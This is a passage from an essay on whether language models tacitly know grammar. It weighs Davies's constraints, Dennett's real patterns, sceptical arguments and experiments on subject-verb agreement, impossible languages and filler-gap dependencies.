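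The example is another reason to trust reversals more than deletions in language models. If deleting a direction from the activations ruins agreement everywhere, many separate habits may have lost something they all needed, like the cells without nutrients. A reversal that turns plural verbs into singular ones is harder to explain this way, because a resource that all the habits need wouldn't determine whether a verb is singular or plural.

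### Davies's three constraints

Davies (1990) considered whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains that Davies's account places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as some older AI programs do. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs match it, which Quine called fitting. Davies set three constraints on tacit knowledge.

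Semantic description requires that the inputs and outputs represent something. For agreement, it must make sense to describe the input as having a plural subject and the output as a plural verb. Budding argues that language models easily meet this constraint because they take in and produce words, which have conventional meanings. The causes inside the network do not need a meaning of their own.

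The main constraint, causal systematicity, requires that if a set of inputs and outputs has a common pattern, the network has a common cause that corresponds to that pattern. The constraint is relative to a pattern, so a network could be systematic for agreement with simple subjects but not for agreement in general. The network with the variable n meets the constraint for all 200 sentences, unlike the network with 200 cells.

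The third constraint, syntactic structure, requires inputs of the same kind to share a physical property that determines how the system processes them, as the shape of a key determines which lock it opens. Davies calls such a property "syntactic", but the term here has nothing to do with grammar. If one unit were active whenever the subject was plural, for instance, that unit could set off the same process every time.

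Davies argued that networks with distributed activations fail this last constraint. These networks represent a word as a pattern across many units, and the pattern changes with the context, so "coffee" has slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to all the inputs that contain "coffee", nothing about those inputs can reliably set off the same process. Tacit knowledge requires causal systematicity, which requires a common process, so Davies concluded that this kind of network, from which today's language models descend, lacks tacit knowledge.

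### Nearness and shared directions

Budding accepts Davies's first two constraints but thinks the third is too strict. In a language model, words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Budding proposes that inputs of the same kind, such as the patterns for "coffee", need only be near each other in the vector space, not identical, because the network can then recognise them as similar and process them in the same way.

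But inputs can be close together without being handled by a common process. A system could store 10,000 sentences and choose each new verb by copying the one in the most similar stored sentence. It would treat nearby inputs alike and often get agreement right. Yet changing the verb in one stored sentence would affect only the sentences closest to it, because the system has no common cause for agreement. Neural networks can also separate inputs that are close together, since a unit that switches on above a threshold may respond to only one of two almost identical vectors.

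Grammar in fact requires a network to separate some close neighbours. "Key" and "keys" are similar in meaning but take different verbs, while "keys" and "senators" have little in common except being plural. Suppose a network gave them these vectors, each with only two numbers:

key = (4, −5), keys = (5, −4), senators = (−4, 5)

The distance from "keys" to "key" is about 1.4, and to "senators" about 12.7. A network that relied on nearness would give "keys" the same verb form as "key".

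The same vectors also suggest a better answer to Davies. "Keys" and "senators" share no activation, but each word's two activations add up to 1, while those for "key" add up to −1. A transformer layer can compute any weighted sum of its input activations, so this total can set off the same process for every plural noun. The total is a shared physical property of the kind Davies wanted, even though the activations are distributed. In a real network the totals would vary somewhat with the noun and the context, so his constraint would still need some relaxing, but much less than Budding proposes.

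The linear encodings of number that Lasri et al. and Hao found in BERT are weighted totals of this kind, and BERT uses them to choose verbs. Davies's objection therefore seems factually wrong for grammatical number.

Davies's example of "coffee" is also less of a problem for transformers than for the networks he had in mind. The first vector a transformer assigns to a word depends only on the word and, in some models, its position. So "coffee" starts out the same in both phrases and becomes different only as attention mixes in the other words. This shared starting vector helps with rules about particular words, but not with a rule about plural subjects, which have no one word in common.

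### Edited facts

Budding's evidence that language models meet the main constraint, causal systematicity, comes from work on how models store facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied where GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The activations that mattered most were in the middle layers, in the part of each layer that processes each word's vector separately.

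They then changed the parameters there so that the vector for "Eiffel Tower" would retrieve a different city. The edit was designed for one sentence, but the model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases too, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin generates text saying that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it. Budding infers that the edit changed a causal common factor. If the model had memorised each sentence about the tower separately, changing one would have left the others unchanged.

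The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes affected unrelated facts. Budding suggests that common causes may not have sharp boundaries in networks where the same units take part in many computations. Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty in 2023, when they repeated the experiment and found that edits in other places worked about as well. Finding where a fact matters most therefore does not reveal the best place to change it. Budding allows that a fact may be spread over several layers. But a successful edit may also create a common cause instead of finding one. Meng and colleagues computed new parameters to make the model produce a new answer, and these could override many separate memories of the tower even if those memories had no common source. The experiments on grammatical number are less open to this objection because they changed activations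 and left the parameters alone.

Even if the edits show that a model has one internal cause for each fact, we learn little from them about grammar. All the sentences affected by an edit mention the same tower, so the words "Eiffel Tower" can trigger the process. Among the 200 sentences, a similar edit would change the stored number of "keys" and affect only the ten sentences with that word. The Eiffel Tower edit is supposed to leave other facts unchanged, and Meng and colleagues counted that as a success. Agreement applies to every subject, including subjects new to the model, so an intervention on it should change the verb after "senators" as well as after "keys".

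Budding's paper is mainly about facts and meaning, and takes its evidence for grammatical rules from other work. The experiments on BERT are better evidence that a model tacitly knows agreement. Reversing or removing one linear encoding of number affects the verb after many different nouns, which rules out a list with a separate entry for each sentence. However, the experiments changed only the number information, not the step that turns it into a verb form. A single agreement rule would produce these results, but so would a separate rule for each verb if all the rules use the same encoding.

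### The word "knowledge"

Even if a network has one internal cause for agreement, many philosophers would object to calling it knowledge, and they would make the same objection about people. Stich (1978) argues in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that the states that store a speaker's grammar are not even beliefs. People without training in grammar cannot say how they know that a sentence is grammatical. The judgment simply comes to them, as it does when they see that one object is closer than another without being aware of the small differences between the images in their two eyes.

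Stich gives two reasons for separating such states from beliefs. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, but they have no such access to the rules of their grammar. Beliefs also combine freely with other beliefs, and these states do not. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule r is part of English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe r, you will probably conclude that he is. But if r is only stored in the system you use to understand sentences, you will not conclude this, however many sentences r has helped you understand.

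Evans agreed that tacit knowledge is cut off from a person's other thoughts. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains the point with Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. We may say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but it can use this "belief" only to avoid the food. A person with the same belief could also warn their family or poison an enemy. A rule of grammar is more like the rat's state, because a speaker can use it only for speaking and understanding. Evans added that speakers need not have the concepts that linguists use to state the rule. A child who says "the keys are" may have no concept of a subject or of grammatical number.

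Evans and Davies found good reasons to attribute one set of rules to a speaker instead of another, but Thornton thinks they never showed that the speaker knows those rules. What they call tacit knowledge has no connection with reasons, justification or concepts, so he concludes that it is not knowledge.

Chomsky thought little depended on whether we use the word "know". In *Rules and Representations* (1980), he offered an invented verb, "cognize", to anyone who objected to it. Speakers cognize both the rules of their grammar and the particular facts that follow from those rules. Cognizing is like knowing, except that people may have no conscious access to what they cognize. The scientific question is what the internal system is and how it works, and the answer is the same whichever verb we use. Budding takes a similar approach to language models and sets aside whether tacit knowledge amounts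 to anything stronger. Stich does not dispute that grammatical states carry information or that they help to cause people's judgments, which is all that Davies's account requires.

The objection also gives no reason to treat people and models differently, because if it is right, native speakers don't know the rules of their own grammar either. Speakers do have beliefs about particular sentences, for example that "The keys is on the table" is wrong, but it is much less clear that a model has such beliefs.

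Stich's distinction is still useful because it suggests a test. In Budding's example, changing where the model placed the Eiffel Tower also changed what it wrote about the walk there, so the information was available for other uses, as a belief would be. Number information that only affected verb forms would be cut off in the way Stich describes. This could be true even of a model that can explain agreement. Stich compares an ordinary speaker with a linguist, who has the rule stored and also believes it. A model that has learned from grammar books could be like the linguist, with one internal state behind its explanation of why the verb is "are" and another behind its choice of "are".

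## The real-patterns view: grammar as a true description without a matching part

Davies's account requires a single cause inside the network for each rule it knows. On the real-patterns view, a rule of grammar can be true of a network that has no such cause, as long as the rule makes the network's behaviour much easier to predict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea to explain how people can have beliefs even if no separate thing in the brain corresponds to each one.

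### Dots, gliders and beliefs

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) begins with a 900-dot picture of five black bars. A sender can list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or give a short rule, "ten rows of ninety dots, ten black, then ten white, and so on". If nine dots are the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of exceptions, which takes about 10 bits per dot, and still save most of the 900 bits. If half the dots are wrong at random, the exceptions take at least as many bits as the rule saves. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item, even if nobody has thought of that description.

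His second example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, stays as it was if exactly two were, and is otherwise off. One arrangement of five "on" cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rule, no cell moves, and the glider consists of different cells as it travels. Yet someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict that this one will be 100 cells further on after 400 steps, provided nothing gets in its way. In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and similar shapes and run a chess program on it, and the easiest way to predict what this vast grid would do next would be to work out a good chess move.

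Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way. We can easily predict that people will duck if they see a brick coming, but trying to predict it from the physics of light and nerve cells is hopeless. Fodor explained the success of such predictions by supposing that each belief is a structure in the brain. Dennett replies that many small causes can together produce an orderly result. Birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in a wing represents those principles.

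### Grammar in people and networks

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, apply this idea to grammar. If researchers traced every step by which a model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", they might find a complicated set of processes that matched "subject" only roughly. They might then conclude that linguists had been wrong about subjects and that a description of these processes should replace the grammar. Futrell and Mahowald compare such researchers to aliens in another of Dennett's examples, who can predict from atomic physics that a person will walk to a coffee shop but don't know that people want coffee. The aliens' predictions are correct, but they miss what all the trips to coffee shops have in common.

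The same argument applies to people, since nobody knows how brains implement grammar either. Futrell and Mahowald quote the linguist David Adger, who compares the structures in generative grammar to quarks. These structures best explain what linguists observe, even though linguists don't know exactly what they correspond to.

If this is right, an untidy mechanism does not refute the claim that a model knows grammar. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. Grammar books don't mention these separate encodings, but the rule of agreement can still be true of BERT.

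The rule can also be true of a model that makes mistakes. Futrell and Mahowald report results for GPT-2 on sentences like "The key to the old cabinets is". When the subject was plural, GPT-2 always gave the right verb a higher probability. When it was singular, it did so in 79% of cases. People produce the right verb in 85% of such sentences. Dennett's test can be applied to these results by supposing that there were 500 sentences of each kind. If a rule is wrong in a proportion p of N choices, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about

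N × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

bits. Knowing the rule then reduces the cost of describing GPT-2's choices as follows.

| Description of GPT-2's choices | Bits for 1,000 choices, besides the rule |
|---|---|
| A list of every choice | 1,000 |
| The verb agrees with the subject, with 10.5% random errors | 485 |
| The same, but with errors only after singular subjects, at 21% | 371 |

Stating the rule also takes some bits, but only once, however many sentences there are. Agreement is therefore a real pattern in GPT-2's behaviour, although an imperfect one. The last row is a more accurate description than the one above it, but Dennett would count both as real. He allows that two descriptions could do equally well overall while disagreeing about particular cases, with no further fact making either one correct. Quine's two grammars that allow the same sentences could both be real patterns,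 so on this view there need not be a single correct grammar of the kind Chomsky and Davies were looking for.

Futrell and Mahowald also use the idea to explain why language models succeed. A network can predict text well only if it finds regularities that summarise what it has seen. They borrow an example from Stephen Wolfram. Written as a decimal, 3227/555 is 5.8144144144..., with 144 repeating forever, so anyone who notices the repetition can tell that the millionth decimal is 4 without doing the division. If grammar makes text predictable in a similar way, training a network to predict text should favour internal states that capture grammar. This is a hypothesis about what is inside the network, and they want researchers to look for the mechanisms rather than find a pattern in behaviour and "declare victory". But they think grammar can be real even if the search fails.

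### Text, minds and the Game of Life

The journal published the article with 25 commentaries. In *The language of real patterns* (2026), Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the sentences people produce or in the minds that produce them. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition want to explain minds, whereas engineers build language models to predict text, and it is not yet known whether the two have found the same patterns.

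Nefdt and Ladyman also think the Game of Life may support the opposite view. Its basic rules are simple and exact, and complicated shapes emerge from them. Futrell and Mahowald instead describe a neat grammar that emerges from a messy network. If language were like the Game of Life, formal grammar might be the simple underlying system, and the statistics of usage its complicated result.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to this belief. They still believe it, and knowing this helps predict what they will say if asked. The Game of Life also supports the objection less than it seems to. In the grid that plays chess, the rules at the bottom are simple, the mass of gliders above them is very complicated, and the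 rules of chess that describe the whole are simple again.

This reply explains how a neat pattern can arise from a messy system, but it leaves open where the pattern is. Agreement is a pattern in any English newspaper, so containing the pattern isn't enough for knowing grammar. The pattern belongs to a model only if it covers what the model would do with sentences nobody has written yet. Nefdt and Ladyman make a similar point when they say that real patterns depend on "modal structure", meaning what could or could not happen as well as what does. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language insofar as they capture this structure.

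### Patterns and algorithms

In another commentary, *Keeping it real* (2026), Millière accepts the real-patterns view but thinks it is too weak. Many stable statistical regularities count as real patterns, while a linguistic theory is traditionally a hypothesis about an algorithm that builds and transforms structures step by step. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by replacing part of a model's activations for one sentence with the corresponding part from another. If the verb the model produces changes as the algorithm predicts, across many sentences, they have evidence that the model carries out those steps. If it doesn't, the model may get the same results another way, which might lead linguists to reconsider how people do it.

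Futrell and Mahowald share Millière's enthusiasm for these experiments but expect less tidy answers. They argue that anyone who requires a circuit that implements a rule exactly will not find linguistic competence in a brain either, because brains are also distributed systems that often compute approximately. They also warn that a sufficiently flexible method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there.

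Part of this disagreement is about what a grammar is. If, as Chomsky held, a grammar doesn't specify the steps for processing a sentence, a model could fit the grammar perfectly while using some other algorithm, and Millière's experiments would answer a further question about how it does so. But they could also let us predict what will happen when someone alters the network instead of the sentence, which we can't do from a description of behaviour.

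### Mixed mechanisms and graded categories

A model may use several mechanisms for the same task, which is one reason to expect untidy answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism. At the lowest level, a model has an internal feature that unites different appearances of one thing, such as the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. At the next level, it connects such features into facts and tracks changes in the world. At the highest, it has a compact circuit that captures the principle behind many facts, so it no longer needs to memorise them separately.

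Beckmann and Queloz stress that the higher mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones, such as memorised passages, statistics about short word sequences and rules of thumb. They therefore think we should ask which mechanisms handle a particular task, rather than what level language models have reached in general. If circuits responding to "keys" and "cabinet" favoured different verb forms, the agreement rule would still describe the model well as long as the model usually produced the correct form. But a researcher who knew about both circuits could also predict when the model would fail, while one who knew only the rule would have to treat those failures as noise.

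Grammatical categories may also be less sharp inside a model than in a grammar. Futrell and Mahowald cite work by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found that BERT represents subjects in a graded way. The subject of a passive sentence, such as "the keys" in "The keys were lost", counts as less of a subject than the subject of an active verb with an object. Drawing a line and calling everything on one side a subject would lose this information. In the lecture *What can language models tell us about language?* (2026), Futrell concludes that syntactic structures don't have to be discrete and symbolic.

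A graded network can nevertheless fit a theory with sharp categories. McCoy's commentary, *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), describes a network that he and colleagues first trained on many artificial languages that all obeyed one formal theory of syllables. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only from far more data. McCoy suggests that one can describe such a system as discrete at an abstract level and as graded at the level of the network. He sees this as a way to combine the strengths of generative and usage-based linguistics, and cites a 2025 paper by Boleda whose title describes language models as "a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language". Dennett's view explains how both descriptions could be true, since the discrete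 one is simpler and the graded one accounts for more of the exceptions.

### A table with the same answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up each input in an enormous table. Suppose such a table contains every verb choice a good language model would make. The agreement rule compresses the table's answers exactly as much as the model's, because they are the same answers. Changing "key" to "keys" in the input changes the verb in both. If a grammar only has to describe and predict behaviour to be real, it is as real in the table as in the model, and the view cannot explain why only the model knows agreement.

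In practice, nobody could build the table. Even if it covered only subjects with four nouns, such as "the keys to the cabinet in the hall of the house", a vocabulary of 1,000 nouns, each singular or plural, and 1,000 verbs would require 2,000⁴ × 1,000 entries, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶. That is about 40,000 for every parameter of Llama 3.1 405B. Any table small enough to build would soon lack an entry for a new sentence, so we can use new sentences to distinguish language models from such tables. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained language models on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", although a table of their training sentences would have had no entry for either.

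This doesn't help with Block's imaginary table, which has no gaps. To exclude it, a defender of the view has to consider how a system produces its answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to handle new ones. The network usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, as if it had replaced a table with a rule. A defender could require that a system's internal workings, and not just its behaviour, be compressed in this way. But that is a condition on internal causes, much like the one Davies proposed. The real-patterns view gives a good account of what makes a grammatical description true, but it needs such a condition to explain why the table doesn't know grammar.

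The view still allows evidence against a particular claim. When GPT-2 fell to chance on reflexive pronouns after "promise", the grammatical rule did not shorten the description of its choices on those sentences, because listing the exceptions took as many bits as listing the choices. "Follow the nearest noun" described GPT-2's behaviour better. Failing to find a matching component is much weaker evidence. Futrell and Mahowald discuss the example of c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree that many grammatical rules refer to. If researchers failed to find it in a model, they might have used the wrong method, the model might manage without a relation that people need, or people might not need it either.

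## The sceptical view: predicting text is not knowing a language

A sceptic can accept that a grammar describes a language model's output well and still deny that the model knows the language. Some sceptics hold that models have no grammatical knowledge, only statistics about strings of words. Others allow that a model might know some grammar but think this tells us nothing about what people know. Either claim could be true without the other. A chess program can play chess even if the way it chooses a move reveals little about how a grandmaster chooses one. Conversely, a 5-gram model knows no grammar, but its BLiMP scores still suggest how far a child could get by noticing short word sequences.

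### Strings and structures

In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call language models useless for linguistics. They describe them as probabilistic models of "externalized" strings, meaning flat sequences of words as people say or write them. They trace the approach to 1913, when the mathematician Andrey Markov analysed how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. In their view, human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, which determine what a sentence means. They deny that language models form these structures.

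Murphy and colleagues, who set the "glarts" question, similarly hold that models capture statistical regularities in text but don't infer grammar as people do. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT memorise rather than learn.

The argument goes back to two examples Chomsky published in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, but presumably neither had occurred in English before. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, Chomsky inferred that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English. That is true of a model that only counts exact word sequences. But Futrell and Mahowald argue that sceptics are wrong to infer that a system trained on strings can represent only strings, since people learn to speak from sound waves and can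 represent more than sounds.

A grammar that assigns probabilities to strings can also be hierarchical and recursive. Suppose such a grammar expands a noun phrase into an article and a noun 80% of the time, and into a noun phrase plus a prepositional phrase 20% of the time. Every prepositional phrase contains another noun phrase, so the same choice comes up again. The grammar can produce "the keys", "the keys to the cabinet", "the keys to the cabinet in the hall" and so on without limit. Leaving aside the choice of words, "the keys" has probability 0.8 and "the keys to the cabinet" has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128.

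Training on text therefore doesn't rule out grammatical knowledge. Experiments like those on grammatical number in BERT are needed to find out whether a particular network has any. Futrell and Mahowald concede that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do, so a sceptic can still dispute whether a model knows a given construction.

### The gap between competence and performance

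Dupre (2021) argues in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* that language models are unlikely to reveal what people know about their language, even if the models' output were flawless. Suppose GPT-3 never produced an unacceptable sentence and could produce any acceptable one. It would have learned a function that Dupre calls f_Perf, which generates everything speakers might say. Linguists are looking for a different function, f_Comp, which builds the mental structures behind speech. Nobody can observe those structures, so nobody can train a network on them directly.

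This matters because performance may, in Dupre's view, differ from competence by far more than noise such as slips and hesitations. Ordinary speech may include sentences that the grammar doesn't generate, such as "Alejandro said what?" or "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier". A grammar that allowed for them would be more complicated, which would make it harder to explain how children acquire it or how it evolved. Dupre therefore suggests treating them as exceptions that speakers learn separately. A network trained on text learns from these sentences along with the rest, and nothing in its training marks them as exceptions.

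Speech also leaves out structure. On the standard generative analysis, "The team that the millionaire bought lost" contains two copies of "the team", one as the subject of "lost" and one as the object of "bought", but speakers pronounce only one. A network could predict the words perfectly without representing the silent one.

Linguists disagree, for instance, about whether "Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly" involve the same grammatical operation. If Dupre is right, we would learn little about people by checking whether a network processes the two sentences alike, because the network only has to predict the right words. Linguists can also draw on evidence from other languages, brain research and children's mistakes, none of which affects how engineers train a network.

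The argument assumes that linguistics is a branch of psychology and that much of grammar is hard to recover from what people say. Dupre accepts that the second assumption is controversial and makes the conclusion conditional on it. Ladyman and Nefdt question whether the argument works for theories, such as construction grammar, that keep much closer to the words people pronounce. In *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2024) adds that Dupre's doubts about recovering hierarchy from word order seem to conflict with the results of structural probes.

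Children also hear only performance, yet they acquire competence. Dupre argues that innate, specifically linguistic structure helps them do this, and that networks have no such structure. The argument therefore also relies on innate grammar, which is disputed.

Even if every premise is true, a model may still know that "are" agrees with "keys", because agreement, unlike a silent copy, can be heard in the verb. Dupre also allows that once linguists have described competence, networks could help test how much of it children could learn from what they hear.

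### Levels of explanation

Two commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article, one by Resnik and one by Nair and Phillips, give a different reason for scepticism. Both use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels at which a system can be explained: what it works out (the computational level), the steps it takes (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (the implementational level). An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add, but they use different steps and different parts. Similarly, a model that chooses the same verbs as people may not choose them in the same way.

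As Futrell and Mahowald report, Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Nair and Phillips think models are useful for estimating how difficult a sentence is, but they consider this separate from describing the mental steps people take to understand it.

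There is some evidence that language models process sentences differently from people. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) cites a 2024 study of sentences whose structure readers misread at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". The models' surprisal consistently underestimated how hard people find such sentences.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that language models could teach us about human language even if the mechanisms differ, just as dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks. They also expect the mechanisms to converge to some extent, as has happened with artificial networks and the visual system. Resnik doubts the comparison with vision, because language breaks down into very different subproblems.

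Resnik's argument assumes much less than Dupre's. It depends only on the fact that there can be several ways to compute the same thing, not on innate grammar, silent copies or a wide gap between competence and performance. It also proves less, because Dupre places linguistic theory at the computational level, where Resnik seems to accept that models and people may be alike.

### Impossible languages

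Another objection is that neural networks can learn to approximate almost anything, so their ability to approximate English is uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald compare this with a complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the motions of the planets. Enough epicycles can fit any path, so a good fit is not evidence of how planets really move.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made a testable version of this objection. They argued that people have an innate universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn, while programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The usual example of an impossible language is one whose rules depend on counting words rather than on phrases. Because they accept that the programs learn possible languages, their argument supports the claim that the programs are unlike people,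 but not that the programs know no grammar.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (*Mission*, 2024) tested it by systematically altering a collection of English text and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. The table shows how some of these alterations would change the sentence about the keys. R is a marker inserted at a random point.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | No fixed order |
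| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | cabinet on the keys table to are the the (for example) |
| Fixed shuffle within each group of three | to the keys are the cabinet table on the |
| Every other word first, then the rest | the to cabinet on table keys the are the |
| Partial reversal, after the marker | the keys to R table the on are cabinet the |
| Full reversal | table the on are cabinet the R to keys the |

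In another set, the "hop" languages, verbs lost their endings and a separate marker showed whether the verb was singular (S) or plural (P). The control language put the marker right after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf". Another language put it four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P".

Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely words. The controls had the lowest perplexities. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then shuffles within small groups. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the hop languages differed very little from theirs. When they looked only at the number markers, the model trained on the control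 predicted them better.

They concluded that GPT-2 does not learn possible and impossible languages equally well. They suspect the cause is its preference for information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. A random shuffle has no word order to learn. A shuffle that is fixed for each sentence length is in effect a different random language for every length, so any learner would find it hard. They think the languages that matter are those GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English, and that these show it lacks human biases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language was harder than its control, and that a model can share some human biases without sharing all of them.

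Later experiments have mostly found a smaller difference between how well models learn possible and impossible languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on impossible versions of each. In most cases it learned both equally easily, and sometimes it learned the impossible version more easily. Perplexity varied much more between languages than between a language and its impossible versions. However, they seem to have trained only one model on each version, while Kallini and colleagues trained five. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supports Kallini and colleagues, reporting that models perform differently on possible and impossible languages.

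*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to larger models. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was higher on each altered language than on its control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
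| Every other word first | 30.3 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |

The largest model hardly distinguished the last two languages from their controls. But the Llama and Qwen models had been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so these figures measure how well the models adapt what they know to a new word order. The relevant comparison with a child is which language an untrained network would find easier, which these figures don't measure.

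The experiments may also test the wrong contrast. Hunter, in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, objects that none of the comparisons involves a rule based on phrases. In the control for the hop languages, for example, a learner can place the marker straight after the verb without knowing anything about phrases. A better comparison would be with a language that puts the marker after the object. That rule would produce "They clean the bookshelf P every Sunday", while the counting rule would produce "They clean the bookshelf every Sunday P". A learner with a human-like bias should find the phrase-based rule easier.

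It is also unclear which rules people can learn. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment in which Musso and colleagues taught people real and impossible rules. Bolhuis and colleagues stress that a brain network including Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If so, learning impossible rules doesn't by itself separate models from people, though how each learns them might.

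Together, the experiments count against the idea that language models share all the biases of human learners. They have little bearing on whether a model knows English, because a person who also learned backwards English would still know ordinary English.

### Learning where the gaps go

The dispute over innate grammar is also about how much a learner can work out from a realistic amount of language. Generative linguists argue that children end up knowing more about grammar than they could learn from what they hear, so some of this knowledge must be innate. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Researchers can use a network with no built-in grammar to test it, because they control exactly what text the network receives.

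Much of this work concerns filler-gap dependencies, in which a displaced phrase (the filler) belongs to a later gap, as in "what did she buy __". A model that has learned the dependency should assign a low probability to "a hat" after "I know what she bought", because a gap belongs there. After "I know that she bought", it should assign a high probability to an object such as "a hat" and a low probability to a gap. Wilcox and colleagues found this pattern in several networks, which were also sensitive to some of the limits on where gaps can occur. They concluded that a learner can acquire the dependency without innate knowledge specific to language.

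In 2024, Lan, Chemla and Katzir answered with rarer sentences in which one filler has two gaps. "Which report did she file __ without reading __?" contains a parasitic gap, and "Which report did she write __ and he read __?" is an example of across-the-board movement. Networks trained on about as much text as a child hears did not learn these patterns adequately. Adding examples of them to the training text improved one network considerably. This suggests that the network could learn the patterns but ordinary text contained too little evidence of them, as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus predicts. But a different kind of general-purpose learner might make better use of the same text, so the result doesn't show that people need innate grammar to learn these patterns.

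Results since then are mixed, according to Suzuki and Sugawara. In a 2025 study by Ziv and colleagues, many models did poorly on parasitic gaps, across-the-board movement, and a rule that allows "Who did she say left?" but not "Who did she say that left?". In the same year, Johnsen found that the judgments of models trained to follow instructions, including those about parasitic gaps, generally reflected hierarchical structure. Such models have usually been trained on far more text than any child hears, so their success shows that text can be enough to learn to make these judgments, but not that the amount a child hears would be enough.

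Suzuki and Sugawara say that children hear under 100 million words by about age 13, and that standard models are trained on thousands to hundreds of thousands of times more. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for model developers, limits training text to 100 million words. The best entries have matched much larger models on tests of grammar, but many of them went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

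*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a model's training text should resemble what children hear in content and quality as well as amount, and that researchers should compare when models and children learn each construction. By that standard, earlier evidence that models share one representation across filler-gap constructions doesn't establish what children need in order to learn those constructions, because the models' training data was unlike a child's. The basic dependency seems learnable from modest amounts of text, but nobody has shown the same for the rarer patterns.

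None of this decides whether a trained model knows the rules. Someone who needed a thousand lessons to learn to swim can still swim. Bolhuis and colleagues also object to the energy that models use, comparing a data centre drawing 70 megawatts with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. The difference is a good reason to think that models and brains learn differently, but not that only brains have learned.

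### What a language model is a model of

Bolhuis and colleagues say that a model in science is a theory of the mechanism behind a phenomenon. Language models clearly aren't such theories. But scientists also use models for other purposes, and several philosophers think we can learn about language from a language model even if it isn't a theory of the human mind.

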